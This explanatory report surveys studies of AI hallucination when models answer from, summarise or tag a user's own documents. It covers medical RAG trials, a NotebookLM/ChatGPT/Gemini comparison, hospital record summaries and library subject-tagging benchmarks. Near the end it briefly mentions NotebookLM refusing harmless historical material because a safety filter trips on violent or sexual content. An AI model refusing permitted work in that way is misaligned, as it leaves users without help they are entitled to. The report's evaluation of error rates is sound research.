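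| Change | Wrong (90% found) | Right (90% found) | Wrong (78% found) | Right (78% found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 85.5% | 12.7% | 74.1% |
| Half as many failed searches | 6.8% | 90.3% | 8.9% | 84.6% |
| Half as many errors when the passage is found | 6.3% | 87.8% | 10.8% | 76.1% |
| Half as many false answers when it isn't | 6.5% | 85.5% | 8.3% | 74.1% |

More careful reading removes the most wrong answers with the better search, though only by a small margin. Getting the model to decline helps most with the weaker search, where careful reading helps least. Only better search greatly increases the number of right answers, because a model that declines still leaves the user to look for the answer by hand. Better search is therefore probably the most valuable improvement for somebody with a large and messy collection.

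The calculation also shows why it matters how models behave when they answer from memory. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience resembles f because it excludes questions the model got right. If Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% applied here, the first example would produce 5.6% wrong answers. With Claude Fable 5.1's rate of 69%, it would produce 11.4%. General knowledge questions are a rough stand-in for questions about private notes. The test's prompt also tells models to decline when unsure, so a notebook without that instruction could do worse.

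## Does confining a model to the user's own documents reduce errors?

The fairest test is to ask the same model the same questions with and without the documents, because if the model also changes, it's unclear which change made the difference. Most tests that keep the model fixed use medical sources, because clinical guidelines and official health websites give researchers a definite standard for checking answers.

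### One model, three sources

In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built six chatbots to answer questions about cancer in Japanese, and instructed them to say so if they couldn't answer. Three ran on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5, both old models now. For each model, one chatbot relied only on the model's training, one used Google search results, and one used the Cancer Information Service, a website run by Japan's National Cancer Center.

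The researchers put together 62 questions of the kind patients and their families ask, half of which the website covered. They counted a response as a hallucination if it included an invented name, incorrect information or a potentially harmful claim without medical evidence. When asked to recommend a hospital for bile duct cancer in one part of Sapporo, GPT-4 listed three from memory, one under a name that doesn't exist. With either of the other sources, it replied that the text had no information about hospitals in that area.

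| Chatbot | Covered by the website: answered (of 31) | With hallucinations | Not covered: answered (of 31) | With hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from memory | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| GPT-4, Google search | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-4, website only | 22 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-3.5, from memory | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, Google search | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, website only | 30 | 2 | 0 | – |

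On the questions that the website covered, confining GPT-4 to the website cut hallucinations from 12 to none. It also raised the number of answers without hallucinations from 19 to 22, even though the chatbot declined nine questions that the website could have answered. For GPT-3.5, that number rose more, from 16 to 28. Some of these answers were vague, so they weren't all useful. GPT-4 also gave only 22 answers, so its true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 15%.

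Web search helped much less with questions the website didn't cover. GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 of the 16 answers it gave with Google, or 38%, compared with 35% from memory. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in half of its answers with Google and about a third from memory. Search made both models decline more often, but it didn't make the answers they gave more reliable. The published rates don't show this because they are shares of all 31 questions, including those the chatbot declined.

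Some of the errors may have come from the web pages. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both models searched Google and named turkey tail, which the reviewers marked as a claim without evidence. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that such claims came from the search results, although they didn't check. If so, the chatbots accurately repeated a bad source. The same can happen with a user's own notes, since a model that sticks to the Paris note will repeat its error that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899.

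The test probably makes the website-only chatbots look slightly more accurate than they are. The researchers wrote the questions the website covered from its text, which makes the right passage easier to find, and one author classified the responses, consulting a second only about unclear ones. But the drop from 12 hallucinations to none is too large for a few misjudged answers to explain. HalluHard, which used newer models and harder questions, also found that web search reduced hallucinations, though many remained.

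### Weaker and stronger models

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested several models on questions about a German guideline for oral and facial surgery. Each model answered with and without retrieval from the guideline. Across the models, hallucination fell from 42% without retrieval to 4% with it. On 20 questions about a second guideline in the same specialty, it fell from 40% to 4%. An automated judge graded the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

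In an earlier comparison between different models, the one with the guideline had scored 34% higher. The follow-up benchmark tested each model with and without the guideline, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the weaker models. For models that were already strong, the improvement was small or not statistically significant. A strong model can answer many medical questions from memory, so a guideline improves its accuracy less.

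*Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* supports the same conclusion. It tested NotebookLM on 121 questions with and without a set of course notes. With the notes, NotebookLM left fewer questions unanswered, but the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, apparently without the notes, had the highest accuracy. Basic dermatology is covered in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can learn much of it in training.

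No model has learned someone's private notes in training, so supplying them should help strong and weak models alike.

Retrieval seems to help more with less familiar material. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested models using German guidelines on diseases of the brain's blood vessels. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of questions correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 70.6% with retrieval. Wrong answers usually occurred because the search had failed to find the relevant text.

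### Three tools and 300 documents

The medical tests show that giving a model a trusted source reduces errors, but most of the test questions were about a particular fact or recommendation. People often want something less specific from their files, such as an overview of the arguments in a set of readings. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this kind of request on ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*.

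The researchers collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then wrote five prompts. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a ban. Another asked for a summary of the discussion in the "top 5 comprehensive documents", leaving the tool to choose the five. A more specific prompt asked for a comparison of a Supreme Court decision with a *Washington Post* article about the case. The most specific asked for the arguments in that decision point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers.

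Each tool answered the prompts using 10 documents, then 100, then all 300, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. The Supreme Court decision and the *Post* article were in every set. One author read the resulting 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked each hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15 responses) and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini. Faulty responses averaged 3 hallucinations each from NotebookLM, 4 from Gemini and 1.5 from ChatGPT. Half of all the hallucinations were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and 14% were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

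The paper is inconsistent about how many responses ChatGPT and Gemini gave. According to the methods section, ChatGPT gave 10 because of its upload limit, but the results section lists 15 for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. The methods section is probably right. The paper's percentages imply 36 hallucinations in total, and its averages produce that total only if ChatGPT had four faulty responses and Gemini six (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 3). Either way, 40% of each tool's responses were faulty.

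### Attribution drift

The tools mostly erred by adding interpretations that the documents didn't support or leaving out who had said something, rather than by inventing facts. Hagar and colleagues call the second error attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and a source's worries, quoted in a news article, became the tool's own claims. The tools sometimes kept some of the original caution, with phrases such as "is seen as", but without identifying who held that view.

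Attribution drift is hard to spot because the rest of the sentence can be accurate. If a summary states Dr Osei's doubts about the dating as fact, its citation will still point to the right line of the student's notes.

The tools also described documents in ways the text didn't justify, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". Such descriptions are often true, and many readers wouldn't mind them. They are more of a problem when someone uses them to decide how far to trust a document.

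People can disagree about whether a sentence has lost its attribution. If a user asks for the arguments for a ban and the answer lists "TikTok threatens national security", a reader can tell from the question that this is somebody's argument. A second annotator might have accepted some of the sentences the first marked. The paper also understates how often the tools made things up. Its discussion says that the models didn't invent entities or misstate numbers, but its results mention several fabricated quotations and an acronym that a tool expanded wrongly.

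A newer study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), found something similar in medicine. Its system answers from European heart guidelines and then checks its own answers. Most of the claims that the checker rejected had changed a threshold or the scope of a recommendation. More than half of those rejected claims turned out not to be hallucinations, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a model given the right text seems more likely to change the meaning of a sentence than to make up a new one.

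### How much can 40 responses show?

With so few responses, the rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 38% for NotebookLM (2 of 15 responses) and about 23% to 59% for the other two tools combined (10 of 25). If NotebookLM and the other tools were equally prone to error, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between 13% and 40% would take around 40 independent responses from NotebookLM and another 40 from the other tools combined.

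The responses weren't independent either, because each tool answered the same five prompts two or three times. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on the prompt about the court decision and the newspaper article with every set of documents, which accounts for five of their ten faulty responses. Without that prompt, their combined rate would be 5 out of 20, or 25%, and NotebookLM's would be at most 2 out of 12, or 17%. Much of the gap therefore comes from one question, which NotebookLM seems to have handled better.

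Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lead to its retrieval system and its citations. Retrieval alone can't be the reason, because ChatGPT also used it and did no better than Gemini, which had all the documents in its prompt. Citations might help, or the difference might come from the underlying model, the hidden instructions or the length of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes because they tested whole products. They describe their results as directional, not as precise error rates.

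Outsiders also have trouble separating the causes of errors. *MedDiscover* compared a retrieval system for biomedical papers with NotebookLM. With the model fixed as GPT-4o, retrieval made the answers to 20 questions more faithful to the evidence. The researchers couldn't calculate the same measure for NotebookLM, because it shows the passages an answer cites but not the others its search retrieved for the model.

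The products have also changed since the TikTok test in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT was then running GPT-5, and NotebookLM moved to Gemini 3.5 in June 2026. According to Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, the upgraded NotebookLM beat the old one in over 65% of Google's side-by-side comparisons on average, and in 69.9% of those on large documents. These preferences suggest that the product has improved, but they don't measure how many errors either version made. The 13% figure therefore suggests that an older version of NotebookLM still made mistakes on documents it had been given, though less often than its rivals.

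### Legal databases and hospital records

Restricting a model to a set of documents doesn't guarantee accuracy. In 2024, Varun Magesh and others at Stanford tested legal research tools that search professional databases of cases and statutes, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. The researchers had designed many of the queries to be difficult, and they counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it. The models behind such tools have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date.

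The error rate can be low when software also checks the answers, as it did in the system for the heart guidelines. The first round of answers contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After automatic correction, 32 of the final answers, or 1.7%, still had a genuine error. The true share of answers with errors may well be higher, because experts who separately reviewed claims that the checker had accepted found 95% of them clinically correct.

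Hospital records are a harder test and in some ways a closer match to private notes, because many people write them in a hurry and they are full of abbreviations, repetition and corrections. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and others about a tool that summarises an individual patient's notes and is built into the record system of a group of seven hospitals. The researchers collected 706 of the tool's summaries, covering 445 hospital visits or stays.

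They built an automated detector that split each summary into small units of content and checked them one by one. After using 35 summaries to develop and test the detector, they ran it on the other 671, which contained 40,452 units. It flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations.

The hospital summaries did far worse than NotebookLM, even though their percentage is slightly lower, because it is a share of the units within summaries and NotebookLM's 13% is a share of whole responses. The average hospital summary had about 60 units, of which about seven were flagged.

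In a test on five summaries, the detector's labels differed from physicians' on about 3% of the units. If it was wrong that often in the main study and every mistake was a false alarm, the true rate would be nearer 9%. But five summaries are too few to be sure of that 3%, and the detector could also have missed errors. Yesil Science overstates the evidence when it writes that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts, since a flagged unit might be an exaggeration or a sound inference that the notes don't state.

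On average, the tool used 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so the summaries may still have included everything important. But skipping notes can make a summary false as well as incomplete. If the only mention of a penicillin allergy is in a skipped note, the tool might report that the patient has no known allergies.

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that the main obstacle for these tools will be choosing what to read, because patients' records are often too long and complicated for a single prompt. The German guideline study supports this view, since most of its wrong answers began with a failed search. The hospital results suggest that both retrieval and hallucination matter, unless most of the flagged units came from notes the tool never read.

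### How close are these collections to private notes?

Guidelines, judgments and newspaper articles are written for strangers, so they use full sentences, explain their terms and usually make clear who is speaking. Personal notes are more like "ask M re boiler, same as last yr?", which makes sense only to someone who knows who M is and remembers what happened last year.

Researchers seldom test models on such notes. The notes are private, so a benchmark built on them would be hard to publish, and often only the writer can judge whether an answer is right. The study of LINE messages tested search on a real person's chats but not answer generation, and the tests of memory systems used invented people.

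In some respects, private notes should be easier for a model to handle than the collections in these studies. They tend to be short, and a model has fewer chances to make a mistake with a short note than with a Supreme Court decision. A few dozen notes also fit in a single prompt, which removes the risk of a failed search.

Their informality works the other way. If one of the tools could expand an acronym wrongly while working from formal documents, a set of initials in someone's diary gives a model even more scope to guess. Attribution is also weaker from the start. Take these invented notes on a history book:

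> Drought → collapse of the city. Trade routes moved too late to matter?

A model might turn this into "A drought caused the city's collapse, and the change in trade routes came too late to matter." This version drops the question mark, which was the only sign that the second point was a doubt. The note also doesn't show whether the first point is the book's argument or the reader's own conclusion. No model could recover that from the text, and a careful summary would leave it open. If a student writes "author says" or "my view" next to each point, the model can preserve that distinction.

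It is also unclear how often a tool would decline when private notes don't contain the answer. The cancer chatbots declined all 31 questions that their website didn't cover. But people tend to ask their notes about things they half remember writing down, so a search will often find something close to the answer, and a model is more likely to answer wrongly from a near match than from no match. A refusal doesn't prove that the answer is missing either, since GPT-4 declined nine questions that the website did cover. Google warns that NotebookLM may also refuse because violent or sexual content in a source sets off a safety filter, even when the material is historical. A diary or family archive could easily contain such content.

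Without published tests, people can try a tool on files they know well. A useful trial would include questions that draw on several notes, questions about who said what, and a few that the notes can't answer. It would give only a rough idea of the error rate, since a tool that handled 30 out of 30 questions well could still have a true error rate of up to about 11%.

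## How accurate is automatic tagging, and does retrieval improve it?

A tag is a short label that lets someone find all their notes on a topic. There is less to get wrong in a tag than in a summary, because a tag only indicates that the note belongs under it. A tag can still be wrong for a note, and other mistakes are possible depending on where the tags come from.

*Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora* (2026) explains that librarians contrast assigned indexing, where tags come from a fixed list (a controlled vocabulary), with derived indexing, where terms come from the text itself. With free tags, the model can produce any label, so it might tag one note "flat", the next "apartment" and a third "housing". Each label is reasonable, but someone who clicks on "flat" will find only one of the three notes.

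The possible errors are therefore a wrong tag, a missing tag, a tag outside the list and an inconsistent tag. A tag outside the list is the easiest to catch, because software can reject it automatically. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, describe tools that check suggestions against the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a list of about half a million terms that libraries across the English-speaking world use. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT suggested headings for 30 theses, and only about half of its suggestions were both on the list and specific enough.

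The model also needs to see the list of tags, because it can't reliably recall a list from memory. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce entries from the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*. At most about a third of the terms it generated were in the corresponding entry. A person's own list of tags normally isn't in the training text at all.

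Checking a tag against the list confirms that the tag exists, but not that it suits the note. Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, connected Claude to the official list of headings and found in early tests that looking terms up was not enough. The Library of Congress has more than 300 instruction sheets on how to use its headings, and Claude couldn't consult them. Personal tags have rules too, but people rarely write them down. If "work" means only paid work for clients, a model can't infer that from the word, so a short explanation next to each tag would probably help.

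### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually report three measures:

> precision = right tags given / all tags given
>
> recall = right tags given / all right tags
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the right tags for the Paris note are "travel", "Paris", "Ana" and "waiting for reply". A model gives it five tags: "travel", "Paris", "Ana", "architecture" and "exams". Three of the five are right, so precision is 60%. The model found three of the four right tags, so recall is 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%.

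F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. A tool that attached all 50 tags from a list to the Paris note would have perfect recall but only 8% precision, so its F1 would be about 15%.

None of the measures accounts for how much each tag matters. "Waiting for reply" counts the same as "Paris", although it is the only tag that would remind the traveller not to book the hotel yet.

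### Tagging a library catalogue

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMs4Subjects, a competition in which 14 teams built systems for tagging library records. The organisers work at TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Each system received a record's title and abstract, in English or German, and suggested up to 50 subject tags, with the best first. The tags came from a German controlled vocabulary of 204,739 subjects.

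The organisers compared the suggestions with the tags librarians had already given about 28,000 records. Librarians also rated each suggestion for 122 records as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect. The table shows four of the leading systems, judged on their first five suggestions. The strict rating counts only tags rated correct, while the lenient one also counts those rated technically correct but irrelevant.

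| System | How it chose tags | Precision, existing tags | Recall, existing tags | Precision, strict rating | Precision, lenient rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | Classifiers trained on tagged records | 26% | 49% | 46% | 66% |
| DUTIR831 | Language model trained further on tagged records | 26% | 48% | 49% | 70% |
| DNB-AI-Project | Several language models without further training | 25% | 47% | 53% | 74% |
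| RUC Team | Tags copied from similar records | 23% | 44% | 48% | 71% |

Annif suggested five tags per record, but records have only about three existing tags on average, so the highest precision it could reach was about 60%. Its precision was 26%, or about 1.3 correct tags per record.

When librarians judged the suggestions directly, precision roughly doubled. Many of the tags counted as wrong were evidently good ones that nobody had assigned. The increase may be somewhat overstated, since the 122 records were a different mix from the full set, and accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than thinking of it. Even on the lenient rating, between a quarter and a third of the first five suggestions were incorrect.

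Language models didn't clearly improve tagging. Annif, a toolkit from the National Library of Finland, ranked first when suggestions were compared with the existing tags. *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) reports that the developers used a language model only to translate records and write extra training examples, not to choose the subjects. The system from the German National Library (DNB), which relied entirely on language models, came fourth on that ranking but first in the librarians' ratings. Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, suggest that this is because they didn't train it on the library's own tags, so its suggestions could describe a book well without following the library's formal rules.

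Kluge and Kähler's system let the models write free keywords, then matched each one to the most similar term on the list. This guarantees that every tag is on the list, but a good keyword can still be matched to the wrong term. The list had no country names, so when a model suggested a country, the system matched it to an unrelated subject. Rejecting weak matches didn't fully solve the problem, so they added about 109,000 names to the list for matching, then removed them from the results. On a personal list, it would be safer to show the user the unmatched keyword, which might be worth adding as a new tag.

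### How often do people agree on tags?

Librarians chose the existing tags, and other librarians might have chosen differently. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library Catalogers* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings the two libraries gave to the same 82 books. On average, the overlap was 16% for exact matches and 36% when partial matches also counted. *Indexing consistency* (Reich and Biever, 1991) found agreement of 24% and 45% in two samples from organisations that used the same controlled vocabulary.

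Tonta measured overlap as the number of shared tags divided by the total number of different tags the two sides used, which is stricter than F1. In the Paris example, the model and the owner share three of six tags, so the overlap is 50%, while F1 is 67%. An average overlap of 16% corresponds to an average F1 of at most 28%, and 36% to at most 53%. Annif's F1 against the existing tags was 34%. These figures show that low agreement with one set of tags is normal, even among professionals. We can't conclude from them that software is as good as a librarian, because the books and vocabularies differ.

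A much larger study suggests that people agree more than this on a book's subject. *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared the headings that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton gave to 465,187 books. All three libraries used identical sets of headings for only 39.4% of the books, but they shared at least one main concept for 93.3%. Most disagreements were about detail, such as whether to use "Sociology" or "Sociology--Research". Libraries often copy each other's records, which could inflate agreement, but agreement was only four or five percentage points lower among the 67,624 books that three separate agencies had catalogued.

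Tang also found that each library used, on average, 86.9% of the exact headings that the other two agreed on, or 93.0% when only the main concept had to match. A model from DeepSeek that suggested headings for about 2,000 books had an F1 of 16% for exact headings and 38% for main concepts. These results aren't directly comparable, because the model also lost points for missing headings that only one library had used, and it worked from catalogue information rather than the whole book. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that human disagreement doesn't explain all of the model's errors.

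*A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025) includes an example that mixes the two kinds of difference. A book called *Museum Rhetoric* had the headings "museums", "national museums", "rhetoric", "nationalism" and "cultural property". A small Llama model, working without a list, gave ten terms, of which only "museums" and "rhetoric" matched. Two others, "national identity" and "cultural heritage", were close to "nationalism" and "cultural property". A reader might be happy with either version, but in a collection that used both, books on the same subject would end up under different tags.

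Tang and Jiang expect AI to reduce this inconsistency by suggesting the same terms every time for the same item, but chatbots can choose at random among likely tokens, so their suggestions may vary. A fixed list of terms is more dependable, although a model can still apply "travel" to one trip and not to the next.

### Fetching candidate tags from the list

Retrieval can help a model tag a note in two ways. It can search the list for tags that seem to fit the note, or search for similar notes that the user has already tagged.

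When the list of tags is too long for the prompt, it has to be searched first, and the model can't choose any tag that the search misses. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) gives an extreme case. For a collection of EU laws, the 32-tag shortlist made for each document contained, on average, only 31.2% of the correct tags. Even a model that made no mistakes with the shortlist could reach an F1 of only about 47%. If the full list had 100 tags, as the paper says, 32 tags picked at random would have done about as well.

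Tang's study allows a rough comparison, in which the DeepSeek model scored lower when it chose from headings retrieved by a search than when it wrote headings freely. Its F1 was 12% rather than 16% for exact headings, and 32% rather than 38% for main concepts. One reason, specific to libraries, is that cataloguers build many headings by combining parts, so only 41% of the right headings existed as complete entries that a search could find.

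D'Souza and colleagues tried something similar as a baseline in the 2025 competition. They gave GPT-4o a searchable copy of the German vocabulary and told it to return exactly 50 valid tags. It ranked below the teams' systems, and some of its answers contained badly formed codes, so the organisers had to run it repeatedly.

Candidate retrieval may still help a library with 200,000 subjects, since many of the better systems also narrowed down the list in some way. But these results give someone with 50 tags no reason to use it. The whole list takes up a few hundred tokens, so it can go in every prompt. The study of EU laws did this with the 54 labels of another collection. Tang and Jiang also describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 chose subject categories for research datasets from a list in the prompt. The results were promising, but the model had trouble with datasets that belonged to several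 fields.

### Fetching items that already have tags

Similar items that are already tagged can show a model how someone uses their tags, which a list of tags alone can't. *DNB-AI-Project at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task* (Kähler, Konermann and Kluge, 2025) describes a system that uses such examples. For each new record, software finds the eight most similar records in the training set and puts them in the prompt with their tags. For a text about work in old age, for example, the prompt included a study of gradual retirement tagged "partial retirement", "labour supply", "human capital" and "impact analysis". A model then suggests keywords for the new record, software matches them to the tag list, and a second model ranks the results.

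The researchers compared this system with their earlier one, which used the same fixed examples for every record but combined the answers from 20 calls to language models. The version with retrieved examples did worse, with an F1 of 24.7% against 30.1%, though its keyword step used less than 2% as much computing. On a smaller development sample, the scores were much closer, at 31.1% and 32.8%. The researchers suspect that the final test records were less similar to the training records than the development records were, which would have made the retrieved examples less helpful.

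A year later, *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on German academic books and got the opposite result. Using only the titles, the system reached an F1 of 45.3% with retrieved examples and 38.2% with fixed ones. The retrieval system could draw on 951,104 tagged titles, about ten times as many records as before, so it had a better chance of finding close matches. The best trained classifier reached 46.7%.

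Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval, because the systems also used different models and different numbers of calls. But in both, the system with retrieved examples used fewer and smaller models, so its win in 2026 is fairly good evidence that close examples help. RUC Team's result also suggests that they help. Its method mainly copied tags from similar records, and it came first in the part of the 2025 competition that covered the library's core technical subjects.

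Systems that copy tags from similar items typically err by copying tags that don't apply. *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrongly tagged a linguistics book with "English", "Spanish" and "Romance languages", all of which were on a similar book. That book also had the tag "German", which did apply, but the system left it out. In the same way, if someone's last three trips were with Ana, a system could easily add the tag "Ana" to their note about travelling alone.

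The best trained classifier is impractical for a personal collection because it needs far more training data than one person has (951,104 tagged examples). The method with fixed examples needs only 8 to 12 per prompt, which a user could tag by hand in a few minutes. Language models also did relatively well on rare tags in the 2026 benchmark. When rare tags were given more weight, the system with retrieved examples scored 43.6% on book titles, compared with 42.1% for the best classifier. This comparison is more relevant to a personal collection, where most tags have only a handful of examples.

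The models in these tests were mostly small, and many dated from 2023 or 2024. Today's leading models would probably do better, but people would still disagree about which tags are right.

### Personal notes and bookmarks

Published tests of automatic tagging on people's private notes or bookmarks are hard to find. Some papers that sound relevant are about other kinds of content. The "notes" in *TagLLM* (2026) are posts on a shopping platform, and the tags are meant to improve recommendations. *LLM4Tag* (2025) describes a system for tagging a company's online content. The library studies are the closest substitute, but their error rates don't carry over directly to personal collections.

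A short list should make personal tagging easier, because the model chooses among 50 tags instead of 200,000. But the notes may make it harder, because a library record has a title and an abstract written for strangers, while a note may be six words and an initial. Some personal tags, such as "read later" or "gift ideas", also depend on what the owner plans to do, which may not be clear from the text. Only the owner can judge whether a tag is right, and they might choose differently six months later.

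### What a wrong tag costs

Suppose the tag "travel" belongs on 40 notes, and a tool applies it with 60% precision and 75% recall. Someone who opens the tag will see 50 notes, 20 of which don't belong, and 10 notes that do belong will be missing. The 20 extra notes are a nuisance, but the user can see them and remove the tag. The 10 missing notes are a bigger problem because nothing on the screen shows that they exist.

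Full-text search, which looks for words in the notes themselves, can make up for many of these errors. A search for "Paris" finds the Paris note whether or not it has that tag. Full-text search can also narrow down a cluttered tag, for example to the travel notes that mention a hotel. But searching for "travel" or "waiting for reply" would miss the Paris note, because it contains neither. A search for "lease" would also miss the note about the phone call with the landlady in the earlier example, which never mentions a lease. A tag such as "flat" would have put that note next to the contract.

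Models seem best at the tags that search can most easily replace. Kluge and Kähler inspected their system's errors and found that it did best with specific terms that appeared in the text or in a close paraphrase. It often missed general terms. For example, it suggested "international law" and "European law" for a text that librarians had tagged "law". Retrieval systems that search by meaning can find some notes that lack the exact word, but they can also miss notes.

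Imperfect tags are also more useful to some people than to others. Tang and Jiang describe a 2021 Estonian tagging tool that librarians found unsatisfactory but casual library users found somewhat useful for finding books. In the 2026 benchmark, librarians rated tags from six methods by how well they would work as search terms for a book. The system with fixed examples scored highest, although trained classifiers had matched the existing tags better. The librarians didn't rate the version with retrieved examples.

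Kähler and colleagues recommend favouring precision when software assigns tags unsupervised, and recall when a person reviews them. For personal notes, that would mean assigning a few safe tags if nobody will check them, and suggesting more if the user will delete the bad ones. Missing tags matter most when someone relies on a tag to find every relevant item. Someone who uses the tag "tax" to gather receipts for a tax return can't see which ones the tool missed, and a search for "receipt" won't find a scan without searchable text.

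## Can errors be found without rereading everything?

A false sentence in a summary is harder to spot than a note under the wrong tag, because it looks much like the true sentences around it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper. The summary included the claim that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, which analysed poems about environmental change by community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It didn't study memory, and the figure of 27% appears nowhere in it. The summary was well written, and someone who hadn't read the paper would have had no reason to doubt it.

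People who work on their own notes often have Illingworth's advantage, because they wrote the notes themselves. They gradually lose it as they forget what they wrote. They never had it for articles they saved but didn't read, and those are the ones where a summary would save them the most time.

### What readers notice

Fluent writing can make up for wrong content in users' ratings. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports an experiment in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Some users may have noticed the errors and still given credit for the style, so the equal ratings don't prove that they missed them. Even so, a good overall impression of an answer is weak evidence that it is true.

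*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of the 477 participants sent one ready-made question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the more conversational answers more credible.

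Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that ran a check, which was optional for some and required for others before they could continue. The rest had neither. Nearly half of those with a choice ran the check. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone wasn't enough to lower it. Some people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, which would make checking look more effective than it is.

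Warnings sometimes help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning about possible errors lowered belief in the hallucinated answers but not in the genuine ones. An icon may be easier to overlook than the warning in that study.

### Whether people open citations

Readers can use a citation to catch an error only if they open it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of each answer. The instructions didn't mention references. On every system, students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction ratings were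 mostly above 4 out of 5.

Twelve students are a small sample, and mouse movements can't show whether someone read the name of a source without hovering over it. But these students knew they were supposed to judge accuracy, so people who just want an answer probably check even less. Liao and Sundar's participants may have checked more often because they had a single answer and a button for checking it.

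Experts skip checks too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 peer reviewers admitted that they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Of 75 authors who answered a question about AI-suggested papers, 13 said they cite such papers without reading them.

People who do check seem to become more critical. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked citations more often trusted the answers less. The researchers attached random citations to some answers. When participants checked these, their average trust rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. These ratings don't show how many errors the participants found, because a person can also lose trust in a correct answer.

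### Matching quotations against the source

The simplest automatic check is to ask the model for a word-for-word quotation supporting each claim, then have software search the source for those words. The search needs no AI, and a PDF reader's search box is enough for a single quotation. If the words aren't there, the model has changed or invented them. Searching the poetry paper for "27%" would have exposed the false finding in seconds.

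An exact text comparison involves no judgement, so its false alarms come mainly from formatting, such as a word hyphenated across two lines in the source, or from an error in converting a scan to text. Ignoring spaces, hyphens and punctuation avoids many false alarms.

Matching a quotation to its source proves only that the source contains those words. Suppose a tool states that the lease on the flat now runs to 30 September 2027 and quotes the note about the phone call: "Happy for us to stay till the end of September." The quotation is genuine, so the answer would pass the check, even though it overstates what the phone call settled.

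People often misrepresent the sources they cite. Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies put the rate of these "quotation errors" at 14.5%, according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents software for checking scientific papers. Most were major errors, in which the source contradicted the claim, was unrelated to it or failed to support it.

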